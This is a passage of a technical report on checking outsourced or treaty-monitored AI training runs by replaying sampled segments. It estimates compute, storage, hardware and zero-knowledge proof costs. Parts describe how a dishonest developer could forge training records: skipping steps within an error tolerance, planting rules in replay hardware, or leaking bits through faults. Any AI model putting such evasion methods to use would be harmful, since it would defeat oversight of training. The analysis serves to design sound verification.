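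Su and colleagues instead fix the share of segments to audit in OVIG, their protocol for outsourced fine-tuning. The replay share therefore stays the same at any segment length, which they call the stride. They measured the cost of each operation on one graphics card and modelled a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Qwen3-4B is an open language model. The table shows the results for an audit of 5% of the segments.

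| Stride | Segments audited | Total compute compared with unverified training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 16.5 times |
| 500 | 100 | 1.167 times |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.151 times |
| 2,000 | 25 | 1.143 times |

Stored evidence falls from 90.60 TiB at a stride of 1 to 46.48 GiB at a stride of 2,000, a factor of almost 2,000. Compute also falls as the stride grows, because each audited segment requires fixed work, such as loading checkpoints and checking hashes. The figures imply that this work takes about 24 seconds of committee time per segment, the same as replaying 70 steps.

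A longer stride is better by every measure in this accounting only because the accounting leaves out the number of draws. If the prover falsifies a continuous 1% of the run, 50,000 draws are practically certain to find it, while 25 draws find it less than a quarter of the time. Su and colleagues rely on the provider's deposit to make up for low detection rates. At a stride of 2,000, the deposit they require rises from $493 to $2,436 when the audited share falls from 5% to 1%. A deposit can deter a company that wants to save money on a fine-tuning job, but it is less clear what deposit would deter a state from breaking a treaty.

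The original proof-of-learning scheme from 2021 contains the same trade in a different notation. Jia and colleagues have the prover save a checkpoint every k steps and the verifier replay the Q largest weight changes in each epoch, or pass through the data. For E epochs of S steps each, the formulas are

storage = (E × S ÷ k) × size of one checkpoint,

steps replayed = E × Q × k.

If the verifier replays Q segments of k steps in each epoch of S steps, it re-runs a fraction Qk/S of the training. The prover stores S/k times as many checkpoints as a developer that saves once per epoch. The product of these two quantities is Q, so for a fixed Q, shortening the segments reduces replay and increases storage by the same factor. In the paper's experiments, an epoch had 390 steps. With a checkpoint every 12 steps and one segment replayed per epoch, the verifier re-runs about 3% of the training and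 the prover stores 32.5 times as many checkpoints as it would by saving once per epoch.

If the prover saves a checkpoint only once per epoch, replays still end close enough to the saved checkpoints to pass. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier that replays one segment per epoch repeats the whole training run. To save compute, either the prover must store extra checkpoints or the verifier must skip most epochs.

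### Measuring reproduction error

Without a deterministic stack, the verifier has to decide how much reproduction error to accept. Written out in full, the ratio that Choi and colleagues use is

reproduction error = distance between the replayed and recorded end states ÷ average distance that the two moved from the start.

The verifier finds a distance by squaring the difference in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the recorded segment moved the weights by 10 units, the replay moved them by 10.2, and the two end states are 0.5 apart. The reproduction error is then 0.5 divided by 10.1, the average of the two movements, or about 0.05.

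Forgeries usually score much higher. If the prover invents an end state at the right distance from the start but in an unrelated direction, the error is about 1.4, because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular when there are trillions of weights. If the prover skips the training and records the same checkpoint at both ends, the two end states are 10 units apart and the average movement is 5, so the error is 2. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the movement of the replay alone, which gives the second forgery an error of 1. Error figures from different works are therefore not directly comparable.

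Jia and colleagues instead divide the replay error by the distance between two models trained separately, from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. A result near 1 means that the replay ended about as far from the original as an independent run would. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the normalized error was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time and 0.955 when they replayed all 78,000 steps as a single segment.

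The first of these figures makes the error look too small, because a single step moves the weights only a tiny part of the distance between two finished models. If the weights wandered at random over the 78,000 steps, one step would cover about 1/√78,000, or 0.4%, of the total distance. An error of 0.1% of that distance would then be about a quarter of the step. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem on short segments by dividing the error by the distance the weights move during the segment.

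### Where to set the tolerance

If the tolerance is tight, ordinary rounding differences will sometimes exceed it and the verifier will reject honest work. If the tolerance is loose, the verifier will accept segments that the prover has changed.

Under the rules Su and colleagues use, a single failed segment fails the whole audit, so the risk of wrongly failing an honest run grows with the number of draws. They tested whether they could reuse a tolerance on a different dataset, text length, set of layers or graphics card. On average, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments. The worst case was 1.1%, when they applied a tolerance set on mathematical text to general instructions. With 300 independent draws, the average rate would produce at least one false alarm in 15% of honest runs, and the worst-case rate would do so in 96%.

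Misses are more serious, because a prover that knows the tolerance can deviate by up to that amount in every segment. Drawing more segments doesn't help if they all pass. The tolerance can be large. For Nguyen and colleagues' convolutional network, it varied between 0.05 and 0.84 from one calibration to the next because the network's operations did not repeat exactly. The upper value is not far below the error of 1 that a completely skipped segment produces.

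The one forged segment that passed the test was missing the last 15 of its 50 steps and had a measured error of 0.58. If the weights had moved in a straight line, leaving out the last 30% of the steps would have given an error of 0.3. If they had moved in a random walk, the error would have been √0.3, or about 0.55, which is close to the measured value. Taking the random walk as a rough guide, a prover could skip about 40% of the steps in every segment with a tolerance of 0.65, but not even one step in 150 with a tolerance of 0.05.

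A single distance also doesn't show where the differences are. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the prover changes only one in a million of the example run's weights (2 million weights), it could shift each of them by 50 times the typical movement before the total distance reached the tolerance. To address this, Su and colleagues compute the gradient at the replayed and recorded end states, using the same batch, and take the difference for each weight. They then compare 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the maximum, with the largest values from honest replays on ten types of graphics card, multiplied by a safety factor of three.

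To save time, verifiers can check a random sample of 200,000 weights instead of all of them. In the example run, such a sample would usually contain none of the 2 million altered weights. The check might still detect the alteration, because altered weights usually change the gradients of other weights too, but nobody has tested this at such a scale.

### How a loose tolerance grows with length

Su and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could change a model's answer while staying within the tolerance, at different strides. They chose 100 examples on which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The attacker added a small push towards the second choice to each update, as large as the check allowed, and succeeded if the model switched to that choice. The table gives the share of successful attacks when the check is a plain distance between end states, in the style of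 proof-of-learning.

| Stride | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B | ResNet (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

No attack succeeded at any stride with the percentile check. The targets were the easiest ones available, so the percentages overstate how well an attacker could change an arbitrary answer. The trend is still informative, because honest replays end further apart after more steps, and the verifier has to accept larger differences, which gives an attacker more room. The ResNet column also shows that short segments don't make up for a poor measure.

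These results are consistent with the known forgeries of proof-of-learning records. Nguyen and colleagues say these forgeries take less compute than honest training, but they did not test their own system against such forgers. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the rules, but they excluded attacks on the optimizer state, which makes up more than half of a checkpoint in the example run.

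### Whether error grows faster than movement

Reproduction error is the ratio of the numerical differences to the distance the weights move, so longer segments increase it only if the differences grow faster than that distance. The effect of segment length is different in each of three simple cases.

| How the differences grow | How the weights move | Effect of a longer segment on the error |
|---|---|---|
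| Independent rounding at each step, proportional to √L | Steadily in one direction, proportional to L | Falls |
| Independent rounding at each step, proportional to √L | At random, proportional to √L | Stays the same |
| Each difference causes a larger one at the next step | In either way | Eventually rises |

The last case can arise because a slightly different weight produces a slightly different gradient, which may push the weight further off. If differences grew by 1% per step, they would be 4 times as large after 150 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. At that rate, 150-step segments would be easy to check and 1,000-step segments might be useless. If the differences did not compound, longer segments could be easier to check than shorter ones.

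Theory does not settle which case applies. Jia and colleagues prove that if each step adds independent random noise, the entropy of training, a measure of how many paths the weights could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. But the verifier measures how far apart the paths end, which this result does not cover.

The learning rate may also matter, because developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so the weights move less in each segment. Rounding errors in the gradients shrink along with the updates, but those from storing the weights do not, so the ratio of error to movement could rise late in a run. In an experiment with 12-step segments, Jia and colleagues found that the learning rate had no significant effect until they set it to 1, which made training unstable. But their fixed yardstick would not show a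 change in this ratio. Su and colleagues found that differences between honestly computed gradients were largest early in training and then shrank. They therefore calibrate the tolerance on the first few segments, which produces few false alarms but leaves it looser than necessary for the rest of the run.

A verifier could measure the growth directly by replaying the same 1,000 steps of the example run twice and comparing the two sets of weights every 50 steps. This requires no extra records from the prover and costs 167,000 dollars, or 0.2% of the cost of the run. Measuring it at five points in training would cost 1%. The first measurement would have to come from a trial run or the opening days of training, since the prover needs to know early how often to save.

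Once the verifier knows how the error grows, it can set an upper limit on segment length. Su and colleagues recommend the longest segment for which the false-alarm rate and the strongest attack within the tolerance are both acceptable. This suits their cost model, in which longer segments always cost less. If the number of draws is fixed, the parties should use the shorter of this limit and the cheapest length. In the example run, a limit of 300 steps would make no difference, a limit of 50 would raise the cost from 9% to 15%, and a limit of 10 would raise it to 68%.

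### How far the experiments are from the frontier

| Work | Largest model replayed | Example run's model is larger by | Segment lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters | 80,000 times | 1 step to the whole run |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 16,000 times | 1,000 steps |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 4 million times | 50 steps |
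| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion | 500 times | 1 to 4,000 steps |

The last row understates the gap, because Su and colleagues mostly trained only 25 million of the 4 billion parameters. In one test of honest replays they trained about a billion, and the differences stayed within the tolerance.

Within these limits, the evidence on long segments is mildly encouraging. Jia and colleagues found that replays of 390 steps stayed well below an error of 1 on their scale. Choi and colleagues exposed undeclared code with replays of 1,000 steps each. Segments of 150 steps are shorter than either. But the example run uses batches a hundred times as large as those for GPT-2 and adds up gradients from 20,000 chips. It also chooses different experts for each token, and a rounding difference can change that choice.

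Small experiments are also of little use for estimating cost. At the example run's prices, training the convolutional network of Nguyen and colleagues costs 0.4 cents and storing its checkpoints for a month costs 0.6 cents, so a developer would delete the checkpoints and train the network again.

### When replay is exact

If the training stack is deterministic, the check needs no error tolerance and segment length has no upper limit, because an honest replay ends at exactly the recorded weights whether it runs for 10 steps or 10,000. Segment length can then be chosen with the square-root formula, based only on compute and storage.

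Whether determinism is worth a slower run depends on how short the segments would have to be without it. It might slow the example run by up to 5%. If rounding differences limited segments to 50 steps, replay and storage would cost 6 percentage points more than at the cheapest length, so accepting the slowdown would be slightly cheaper for the prover. If the limit were 100 steps, the extra cost would be less than 1 point, and only the stronger guarantee would justify a 5% slowdown.

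Su and colleagues find that exact replay using the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues has 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own system and needs about 1,149 times the storage. These figures do not apply to a prover that fixes the order of additions instead of keeping rounding logs.

Exact replay also halves the data the prover has to deliver, because the trusted cluster needs the full checkpoint at the start of each segment but only the hash of the one at the end. For 300 draws, the prover delivers 8.4 PB instead of 16.8 PB.

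### Checking less than one step

One step is the shortest segment that ordinary checkpoints allow. In the example run, a step covers 50 million tokens and costs $83 to replay. A verifier with few chips might want to check less, but the record contains only the training states before and after the step, and the verifier has to process the whole batch to reproduce the later state from the earlier one.

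The verifier can check part of a step only if the prover records intermediate results, such as gradients. If the example run uses 20 copies of the model, each copy computes a gradient from a twentieth of the batch, and the software adds the 20 gradients together. If the prover records all 20, the verifier can recompute one for about $4. The verifier must also confirm that the 20 add up to the combined gradient and that the optimizer applied it correctly, which takes very little computation.

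Storing these results for a whole run is impractical. At 2 bytes per value, each gradient takes 4 TB and the full set takes 80 TB per step, almost as much as three checkpoints. Finer records would also take too much space. With the dimensions of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, storing one vector per token from each layer would take 44 TB per step.

The prover could instead produce the intermediate results only for segments that the verifier has drawn. This would extend a suggestion by Choi and colleagues that the prover retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. While retraining, the prover would also hash the gradients of every copy at every step and send the hashes to the verifier, which would then pick one gradient to recompute. The prover would need deterministic software to reach the end state it had already committed to.

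The chance that such a small check catches cheating depends on how the prover cheated. If the prover never trained on the segment, nearly all the gradients it submits will be false, and recomputing any one of them will probably expose it. If it trained honestly except for slipping extra data into one copy's share of one step, only one of the 3,000 gradients in a 150-step segment is false, and a single random check has a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it. A search like Verde's could find the false gradient quickly, but it compares two complete sets of hashes, so the verifier would first have to replay the whole segment to produce its own set.

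## Sizing the hardware the inspectors need

To keep pace with a training run, a trusted cluster needs a fraction of the original chip count equal to the fraction of steps it replays. The example run uses 20,000 chips, so replaying 1% of it takes 200. But 200 chips with 80 GB of memory each hold only 16 TB, and one checkpoint takes up 28 TB. Every training step uses the whole state, so the cluster needs at least 350 chips to hold it, however few segments the verifier replays.

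### Fitting the state into memory

A cluster of 350 chips has room only for the state. The gradients take another 4 TB at 2 bytes per value, which brings the total to 32 TB and fills 400 chips. The cluster must also keep intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass, but it can limit these by processing the 50 million tokens of a batch in small portions. A practical cluster therefore has slightly more than 400 chips, and the estimates below use 400 as the lower end.

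The verifier can get below this minimum with more complicated software. Training needs the optimizer state and the full-precision weights only at the end of each step, so the servers can keep those 24 TB in their ordinary memory. The chips then hold only the 8 TB of working weights and gradients, which fit on 200 chips. If each chip exchanges 20 GB per second with its server, moving the 24 TB in and out takes 12 seconds per step, which is small compared with the 750 seconds a step takes on 200 chips. Chips with more memory also lower the minimum, and the whole state would fit on 98 chips with 288 GB each.

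A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips is a more natural size for an exact replay. If the original run kept 20 copies of the model, each on 1,000 chips, the cluster can divide the model in the same way and process the 20 shares of each batch one after another. It may have to store all 20 gradients until it can add them in the original order, which takes 80 TB in total, or 640 GB per eight-chip server. A smaller cluster has to divide the model differently, so its software must reproduce the original order of additions.

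### How long the replays take

Replaying 300 segments of 150 steps (45,000 steps, or 4.5% of the run) takes 1.9 million chip-hours. The table is for a cluster whose chips are as fast as the original ones and whose storage delivers 100 GB per second.

| Chips | Time for one segment | Time for 300 segments | Loading time compared with replay time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15.6 hours | 195 days | 0.5% |
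| 1,000 | 6.3 hours | 78 days | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 3.1 hours | 39 days | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 19 minutes | 3.9 days | 25% |

Loading a checkpoint takes 280 seconds on any of these clusters, and the chips sit idle while it loads. Over 300 segments, that idle time costs $930,000 on the largest cluster, which has 20,000 chips, and $19,000 on a cluster of 400. If the replay isn't exact, the cluster must also read the recorded end state, which doubles the loading. A large cluster can avoid most of the wait by copying the next checkpoint into its servers' memory while it replays the current segment.

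Whether 195 days is acceptable depends on what has to wait for the result. If the prover cannot release the model until it passes the check, few developers would agree to a delay of more than six months. The largest training runs would more than double in size in that time at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates. If the check only has to deter cheating, the delay matters less, but the prover must keep the checkpoints for the drawn segments until the verifier has finished with them. Storing them costs about $1.1 million over 195 days and $0.2 million over 39 days if the prover deletes them as the replays proceed.

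If the verifier starts earlier and draws segments throughout the 87 days of training, 900 chips are enough to finish the replays at about the same time as the run.

### Separate machines for each party

The estimates so far assume that the prover and verifier share one cluster. Shavit suggests that a trusted third party could run it, or that the two sides could oversee it jointly, with a separate cluster for each type of training chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that such a facility may require new AI hardware or very strict security, because the information inside could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

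Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept for inspecting nuclear weapons, and by his account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits that an inspector could find. He therefore proposes repeating the same computation on at least three clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

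Using three clusters instead of one triples the replay compute from 4.5% to 13.5% of the run's chip-hours and raises the minimum from 350 chips to 1,050. The clusters should come from different suppliers so that they don't share a weakness. Some will therefore probably be slower than the original machines or have to imitate the original chips' rounding in software. The table includes the case where such a cluster needs ten times as many chip-hours.

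| Arrangement | Share of the original chip-hours | Cost at 2 dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster at full speed | 4.5% | $3.75 million |
| Three clusters at full speed | 13.5% | $11.3 million |
| One cluster at a tenth of the speed | 45% | $37.5 million |
| One at full speed and two at a tenth | 94.5% | $79 million |
| Three clusters at a tenth of the speed | 135% | $113 million |

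Slower chips may rent for less than $2 an hour, which would lower the cost but not the time. A cluster of 2,000 chips running at a tenth of the speed would need 390 days.

The penalty for software imitation may be more than tenfold. Cankaya estimates that his imitation program needs only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors to check samples of inference. But his smaller example, 3,200 text sequences, takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 45,000 steps of the example run take about 700,000 times as much, so a verifier would have to run the imitation on AI chips. The penalty on those chips is unknown.

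The parties may not need to run every replay three times. An honest prover knows that every segment should pass. If the verifier's cluster can output only a pass or a fail, the prover can watch the output and object to any fail without repeating the computation. The other two clusters then replay only the disputed segments. With ten disputes, the total is 320 replays, or 4.8% of the run. The prover's remaining risk is that the verifier's machine reports false failures to leak information. Cankaya points out that each deliberate fault can reveal one bit, so the parties should agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

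### The evaluation environment

Cankaya would place the three clusters inside the prover's data centre, each cut off from outside networks. He calls this the auditing or evaluation environment. A check proceeds in five stages:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it has chosen, over a one-way link. The prover can watch the link for signals travelling in the wrong direction.
2. The prover supplies the matching files, and optical splitters copy them to all three clusters. The simplest kind of splitter is two fused strands of glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.
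3. Each cluster checks the files against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. The clusters compare their results. If the results disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the parties investigate.
5. The prover's equipment converts the outgoing light signal into an electrical one and back again, and may change its timing. This removes any message hidden in the light or in the delays. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the prover has not altered the result.

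Arms control has a precedent for releasing so little information. CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, analysed radiation detector readings and showed inspectors only a yes or a no.

Cankaya thinks the environment where the verifier's own machines handle the prover's weights and data could be as small as three server racks. He warns that a leak of even a few bits could be serious, and a small room is much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But his worked examples concern inference, and a training check needs more space. If a rack holds 72 chips, three clusters of 400 chips fill about 17 racks.

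Placing the environment on the prover's site keeps all data there, even encrypted data, and avoids moving petabytes of checkpoints. But every monitored site then needs its own guarded room. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared environments would be better.

He also divides each party's equipment into two parts, which he calls the instructor and the executor. The instructor is a small device that its owner can verify thoroughly. It might be a chip with configurable circuits that only handles files and compares results. The executor consists of ordinary AI chips, which are fast but too complicated to trust. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a computation but withholds the result that the prover claimed, because a compromised executor could return that result without doing the computation.

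This division suits exact replay well. The executor only has to return a hash of the final state, which the instructor compares with the prover's commitment. The instructor's heaviest remaining job is hashing each segment's 28 TB starting state. The Apple M3 that Arun and colleagues tested would take 73 minutes to do this. A cluster of 2,000 chips needs more than three hours to replay the segment, so one modest device can keep up. If the replay is not exact, the instructor also has to measure the distance between two 28 TB states.

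Withholding the result does not fully secure the check for training, because the end state of one segment is the starting state of the next. A random draw of 300 from 6,667 segments contains about 13 neighbouring pairs, and in each pair the second segment's starting state reveals the first segment's result. The instructor should therefore send the segments in chronological order, so that the executor never receives an end state before computing it. The prover could also invent end states by a simple rule, such as adding a fixed pattern of noise to each starting state, and hide the same rule in the executor. Using executors from different suppliers makes this harder, because the prover would have to plant the rule in all of them.

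The main benefit is speed. Each party can use the same type of chip as the original run and avoid the tenfold slowdown, provided it is satisfied that the instructor ensures the chips can be trusted.

### Owning the cluster or borrowing one

A verifier that owns its cluster pays for it all year. At $2 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips cost $35 million a year, or 42% of the cost of the example run. One audit uses them for 39 days and accounts for $3.75 million of that, and the rest pays for idle time. Nine such audits a year would keep the cluster in use almost all year and lower the cost of each to $3.9 million. A cluster of 400 chips costs only $7 million a year, but it can finish just one audit of this size a year.

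The hardware could serve other purposes when it is idle. Shavit suggests that outside auditors could use neutral clusters to examine developers' models without exposing the weights. Routine audits would help pay for the hardware, but each additional program run on the cluster is another possible source of leaks.

Borrowing the prover's machines removes most of the idle cost. If the prover replayed all 300 segments on its full cluster, it would finish in about four days and lose $3.75 million of chip time. This replay alone would prove almost nothing, because the prover already has the recorded end states and could return those without rerunning the segments.

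The verifier would have to ask for something the prover has not already recorded. Shavit suggests asking for additional checkpoints between two existing ones, each with a lower loss than the last. The prover would compute them in its own data centre, and a small neutral cluster would check a few of their properties. That cluster might not need to be capable of large-scale training. But this is a weaker test than replay, because a few spot checks would usually miss a forgery confined to a single step.

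Alternatively, the verifier could take control of 2,000 of the prover's chips for 39 days and use them as an executor. It would first disconnect them from the rest of the data centre and erase them, so that they could not retrieve the recorded end states. To prove that memory is empty, Cankaya proposes filling it with random data and asking for random pieces of that data back within a time limit. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their disks. Even ten hours of erasing would cost only $40,000 in chip time.

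| Arrangement | Time for 300 segments | Yearly cost with one audit | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 400 chips | 195 days | $7 million | Its own hardware |
| Own 2,000 chips | 39 days | $35 million | Its own hardware |
| Borrow 2,000 chips and erase them | 39 days | About $3.8 million | The erasing, the isolation and the instructor |
| Let the prover replay on 20,000 chips | 4 days | $3.75 million | The prover, except where another check confirms the results |

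Borrowed machines are cheapest for a verifier with few runs to inspect, but they give a dishonest prover the most opportunities to cheat, because the prover has had unlimited time to tamper with the hardware. Cankaya lists hidden disk capacity that erasing cannot reach as an unsolved problem. Hidden capacity matters most for inexact replay, where a stored copy of a false end state would pass perfectly. For disputes between companies, or between a company and its own government, the saving may be worth the risk. Rival states would probably want at least their own instructor, and a few of their own executors to repeat some of the work.

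### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of a cluster

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a computation on hidden inputs gave a stated result. The prover does most of the computation on its own machines, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights or the data. If this worked for training, the verifier would not need a trusted cluster.

Cankaya keeps such proofs as an alternative to the evaluation environment and bases his estimates on zkLLM, a system for language models. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the chip could run the same pass in about 0.43 seconds, so the proof took roughly 1,900 times as long.

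Sampling makes that overhead tolerable for inference. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that serves 17 billion requests a day. Setting aside 100 of those chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, yields about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. This small share of the fleet is enough because each proof covers a single short request and the number of proofs needed does not grow with traffic.

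A training step in the example run covers 50 million tokens, uses 200 billion active parameters and includes a backward pass, so it takes 1.1 million times as many operations as the pass in zkLLM's test. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations, proving one step would take 29 years on one A100.

Cankaya also notes that zkLLM's proving time grew only about as fast as the square root of model size. The last column below uses this scaling for the example run and assumes that proving a full training step takes three times as long as proving its forward pass.

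| What the prover has to prove | Cost if time grows with the number of operations | Cost if time grows with the square root of model size |
|---|---|---|
| One step | $0.5 million | $0.13 million |
| 300 separate steps | $151 million | $38 million |
| One 150-step segment | $75 million | $19 million |
| 300 segments | $23 billion | $5.8 billion |

Even under the more favourable assumption, proving 300 segments costs about 70 times as much as the training run. Proving 300 individual steps looks more realistic and would still give a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsified 1% of the steps. But the prover would have to commit to its state after every step, and replaying the same 300 steps instead costs only $25,000.

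The prover cannot easily break a step into smaller units either. Inference requests are independent of each other, but a training step combines the gradients of about 24,400 sequences of 2,048 tokens into one update. To prove one sequence's contribution, the prover would have to commit to each sequence's gradient separately and show that the gradients add up to the total. At 4 TB per gradient, that is 98 PB of data per step.

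Direct tests of training proofs use far smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves complete training steps, needs 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters. The example model is 200,000 times larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens, but its method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Doubling the rank of those added weights, which determines their number, nearly doubled the proving time. This suggests that proving a run that updates every weight would take much longer.

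Rounding is another obstacle because these proofs work with whole numbers. To match the hash the prover committed to, a proof would have to reproduce every rounding decision of the original run. Cankaya regards this as an open problem even for inference.

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The developer doesn't have to prove the training, so the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the run. They estimate 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, by adding up measurements of the main operations. The proof could confirm a claim about what a model can do, but it can't replace replay, because a developer that had trained on undeclared data could pass.

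Proofs are more promising for the parts of training that resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, each rollout comes from one version of the model and can be checked separately. Under the square-root assumption, proving 300 rollouts of 2,048 tokens would take about 260 chip-hours and cost around $500. The prover would also need a special commitment to each model version it used. Liang and colleagues' measurements imply that each commitment would take about three days on one A100 for a model with 2 trillion parameters, so committing to 300 versions would cost about $44,000. A proof might also help at the end of a dispute. Once a search like Verde's has found the one operation on which two replays disagree, the prover could defend its result without revealing the numbers.

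## Adding up the budget and checking published estimates

With 150-step segments and a month of storage per checkpoint, checking the example run by replay costs between 9% and about 25% as much as the original training. At either total, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsified 1% of its segments. The totals differ because of how many clusters repeat the work and how much the checks slow the run.

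| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying 300 segments | 4.5% ($3.75 million) | 13.5% ($11.3 million) |
| Storing 6,667 checkpoints for a month | 4.5% ($3.7 million) | 4.5% ($3.7 million) |
| Pausing to write checkpoints | – | 2.5% ($2.1 million) |
| Slower, deterministic software | – | 5% ($4.2 million) |
| Total | 9% ($7.5 million) | 25.5% ($21.2 million) |

In the low case, one trusted cluster replays the segments at full speed. The prover saves checkpoints in the background and already uses deterministic software for other reasons, so verification adds almost no slowdown. In the high case, the prover, the verifier and a third party each replay every segment. Training also stops for 28 seconds at every save, and deterministic software slows it by 5%.

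In the low case, the prover and verifier pay about the same amount. In the high case, the prover's own costs rise to $10 million and it gets the finished model six and a half days late. The three parties could split the $11.3 million replay cost in that case.

Part of the overhead in the high case is avoidable. If the other two clusters replay only disputed segments, replay falls from 13.5% to 4.8%. Saving in the background reduces the pauses from 2.5% to about 0.7%. The total is then 15%, or $12.5 million, still including the full 5% for determinism.

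### Which inputs change the total most

The table below starts from the low case of 9% and changes one input at a time. The last column assumes that the parties know about the change before training and choose the segment length that minimizes the total overhead.

| Change | Total with 150-step segments | Total at the cheapest length |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a falsified share of 10% (29 draws) | 4.9% | 2.8% |
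| Catch a falsified share of 0.1% (3,000 draws) | 49% | 28% |
| Accept an 80% chance of detection (160 draws) | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Store each checkpoint for a week | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Store each checkpoint for a year | 58% | 31% |
| Pay twice as much for storage | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Replay everything on three clusters | 18% | 16% |
| Replay at a tenth of the speed | 49% | 28% |
| Slow the run by 5% for determinism | 14% | 14% |

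The budget depends most on the amount of cheating the verifier wants to catch, the retention period and the speed of the replay hardware. The first two are policy decisions that the parties can settle in an agreement. The speed depends on whether they can trust ordinary AI chips or have to emulate them on slower hardware.

Choosing the segment length well softens most of these changes, but not the slowdown from determinism, which affects every step.

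If the parties choose a segment length suited to a month of storage and then keep everything for a year, they pay 58%, compared with 31% if they had chosen the length for a year. A treaty that lets inspectors extend the retention period later could therefore cost much more than one that sets a long period from the start.

### Chip and storage prices

The replay share does not depend on the price of chips, provided the verifier pays the same hourly rate as the prover. Storage does, because its share of the run is

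4.5% × (storage price ÷ 20) × (2 ÷ chip price),

with storage in dollars per TB-month and chips in dollars per hour. If chips become cheaper while storage does not, the run costs less but the checkpoints cost the same, so verification takes a larger share. The same happens if a new generation of chips does more computation per dollar.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) also uses $2 per chip-hour, but it allows about $50,000 a year for 81 TB of storage, or about $51 per TB-month. Both prices are budgeting assumptions rather than market quotes. The storage price is for fast storage close to the chips, and an archive that a verifier reads only occasionally could use slower, cheaper storage.

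| Chip price per hour | Storage at $5 per TB-month | Storage at $20 | Storage at $51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| $2 | 5.6% | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| $4 | 5.1% | 6.7% | 10.3% |

These totals are for the low case with 150-step segments. If chips cost 2 dollars and storage costs 51 dollars, the high case's total rises from 25.5% to 32.5%. At those prices, 240-step segments would be cheapest for the low case and would reduce its total from 16% to 14.4%.

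### Costs outside the two totals

The low case is close to a minimum. Background saving would probably slow the run by about 0.7%, and a prover without deterministic software would need repeats and calibration replays that add another 0.45%. These bring the total to about 10%.

The one-month storage time is also an average. If the prover deletes nothing until a month after training ends, storage costs 10.9% instead of 4.5%, which raises the low case to 15% and the high case to 32%.

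Both totals are based on an hourly price for chips. Owning 2,000 chips and using them for only one audit a year would cost $35 million, more than the high-case total. The totals exclude the cost of guards, isolation and the engineers who keep the software reproducible.

Hardware faults in the original run could be a larger problem than any of these. In a silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, far above the memory-error rates that Baker and colleagues cite. At those rates, the example run would contain 420 to 4,200 corruptions. A 150-step segment takes 6,250 chip-hours, so 6% to 46% of honest segments would contain at least one.

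If the verifier requires an exact match, between 18 and 140 of the 300 sampled segments would then fail. Replaying each of them once more would take at most about 2% of the run's compute, but it wouldn't clear the prover, because the fault is part of the recorded training and every correct replay will disagree with the record. The parties would have to trace the mismatch to a single operation and decide whether it looks accidental. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a skilled cheater could disguise deliberate changes as such faults, and they list telling the two apart as an open problem. A check that tolerates small differences would pass many of these segments.

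### What a 1% budget pays for

Suppose the parties agree in advance to spend no more than 1% of the cost of the run on replay and storage. At the cheapest segment length, a budget B pays for

n = B² ÷ 4s

draws, where s is the cost of storing one checkpoint as a share of the run. With a month of storage, s is 0.00067% and a 1% budget pays for about four draws. With a week, it pays for 15.

| Budget | Draws with a month of storage | Chance of catching 1% / 10% falsified | Draws with a week of storage | Chance of catching 1% / 10% falsified |
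|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4% / 34% | 15 | 14% / 79% |
| 2% | 15 | 14% / 79% | 60 | 45% / over 99% |
| 5% | 93 | 61% / over 99% | 372 | 98% / over 99% |
| 10% | 372 | 98% / over 99% | 1,488 | over 99% / over 99% |

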